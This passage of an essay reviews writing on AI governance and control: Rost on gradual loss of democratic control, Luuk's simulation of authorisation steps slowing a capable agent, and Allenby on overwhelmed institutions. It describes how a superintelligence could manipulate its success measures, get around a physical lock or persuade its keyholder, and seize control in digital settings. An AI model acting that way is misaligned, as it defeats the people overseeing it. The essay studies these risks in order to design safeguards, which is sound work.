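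People can sometimes verify a result without following the reasoning, as they did in November 2026 with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Political decisions can seldom be checked this way. No program can certify that a tax system is fair, and a superintelligence might understand the measures of its own success better than its overseers do, and so be able to manipulate those measures. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another.

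He also describes how control could be lost gradually, without a race or an explosion. A legislature sees that the machine handles one problem well and gives it another. Each vote is democratic and sensible, but after enough of them elected bodies have little left to decide, a result nobody voted for.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that people can restrain a machine they don't understand by limiting what it may do and know. On this view, a brilliant system that can't take critical actions is less dangerous than a mediocre one that can. Luuk recommends separate approvals for critical actions, restricted access to dangerous knowledge, and mandatory delays.

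He tests the idea with a simulation in which an agent looks for useful discoveries. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available experiment; otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the experiments are useful. A more intelligent agent, with β₁, then beats a less intelligent one, with β₂, by this factor:

speed-up = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*)

If β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.1, the more intelligent agent is 1.7 times as fast when half the experiments are useful and 4.8 times as fast when a tenth are. With these values, it can never be more than nine times as fast. Intelligence helps the agent choose experiments but doesn't shorten them. When Luuk added ten steps that needed authorisation to a digital version of the task, the advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because fixed waits take up a larger share of a fast agent's time.

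The ceiling of nine follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, so it is not evidence about real machines. His agents can't become more intelligent, invent a quicker experiment or run a thousand at once. But the case for authorisation does not depend on the simulation. If a machine can't act until someone turns a physical key, that person can stop it without knowing how it thinks, unless the machine finds a way around the lock or persuades them to turn the key.

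Luuk admits that these protections are weakest in purely digital settings, where an AI can test ideas and seize control very quickly. He also concedes that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit in time, control would be futile and safety would depend on the machine's goals. He therefore wants to "put physics in the loop", so that critical actions require something software can't do by itself. Companies have a commercial reason to remove such barriers, because customers prefer agents that don't stop for permission.

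Governments may also be too slow to put these limits in place. In *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity*, Allenby (2021) argues that institutions built for slow, scarce information fail when too much arrives too quickly. Overwhelmed citizens turn to quick intuitions and the stories of their own political tribe, which makes careful collective decisions harder. He lists failing institutions and psychological stress among the possible signs that a singularity is starting. These signs are too general to identify a singularity, since the spread of printing in Europe brought many of the same troubles, but such conditions would make it hard to pass a good law about AI.

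If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a law that took two years to pass would apply to systems with horizons about a hundred times as long as those legislators had studied. They could partly avoid this by writing rules that take effect when a model passes a measured threshold, such as a waiting period for much stronger models. Allenby recommends treating the singularity as a scenario rather than a prediction. A government that did so could decide in advance who may order a shutdown and rehearse the procedure, as a city plans for a flood without knowing whether one will come.
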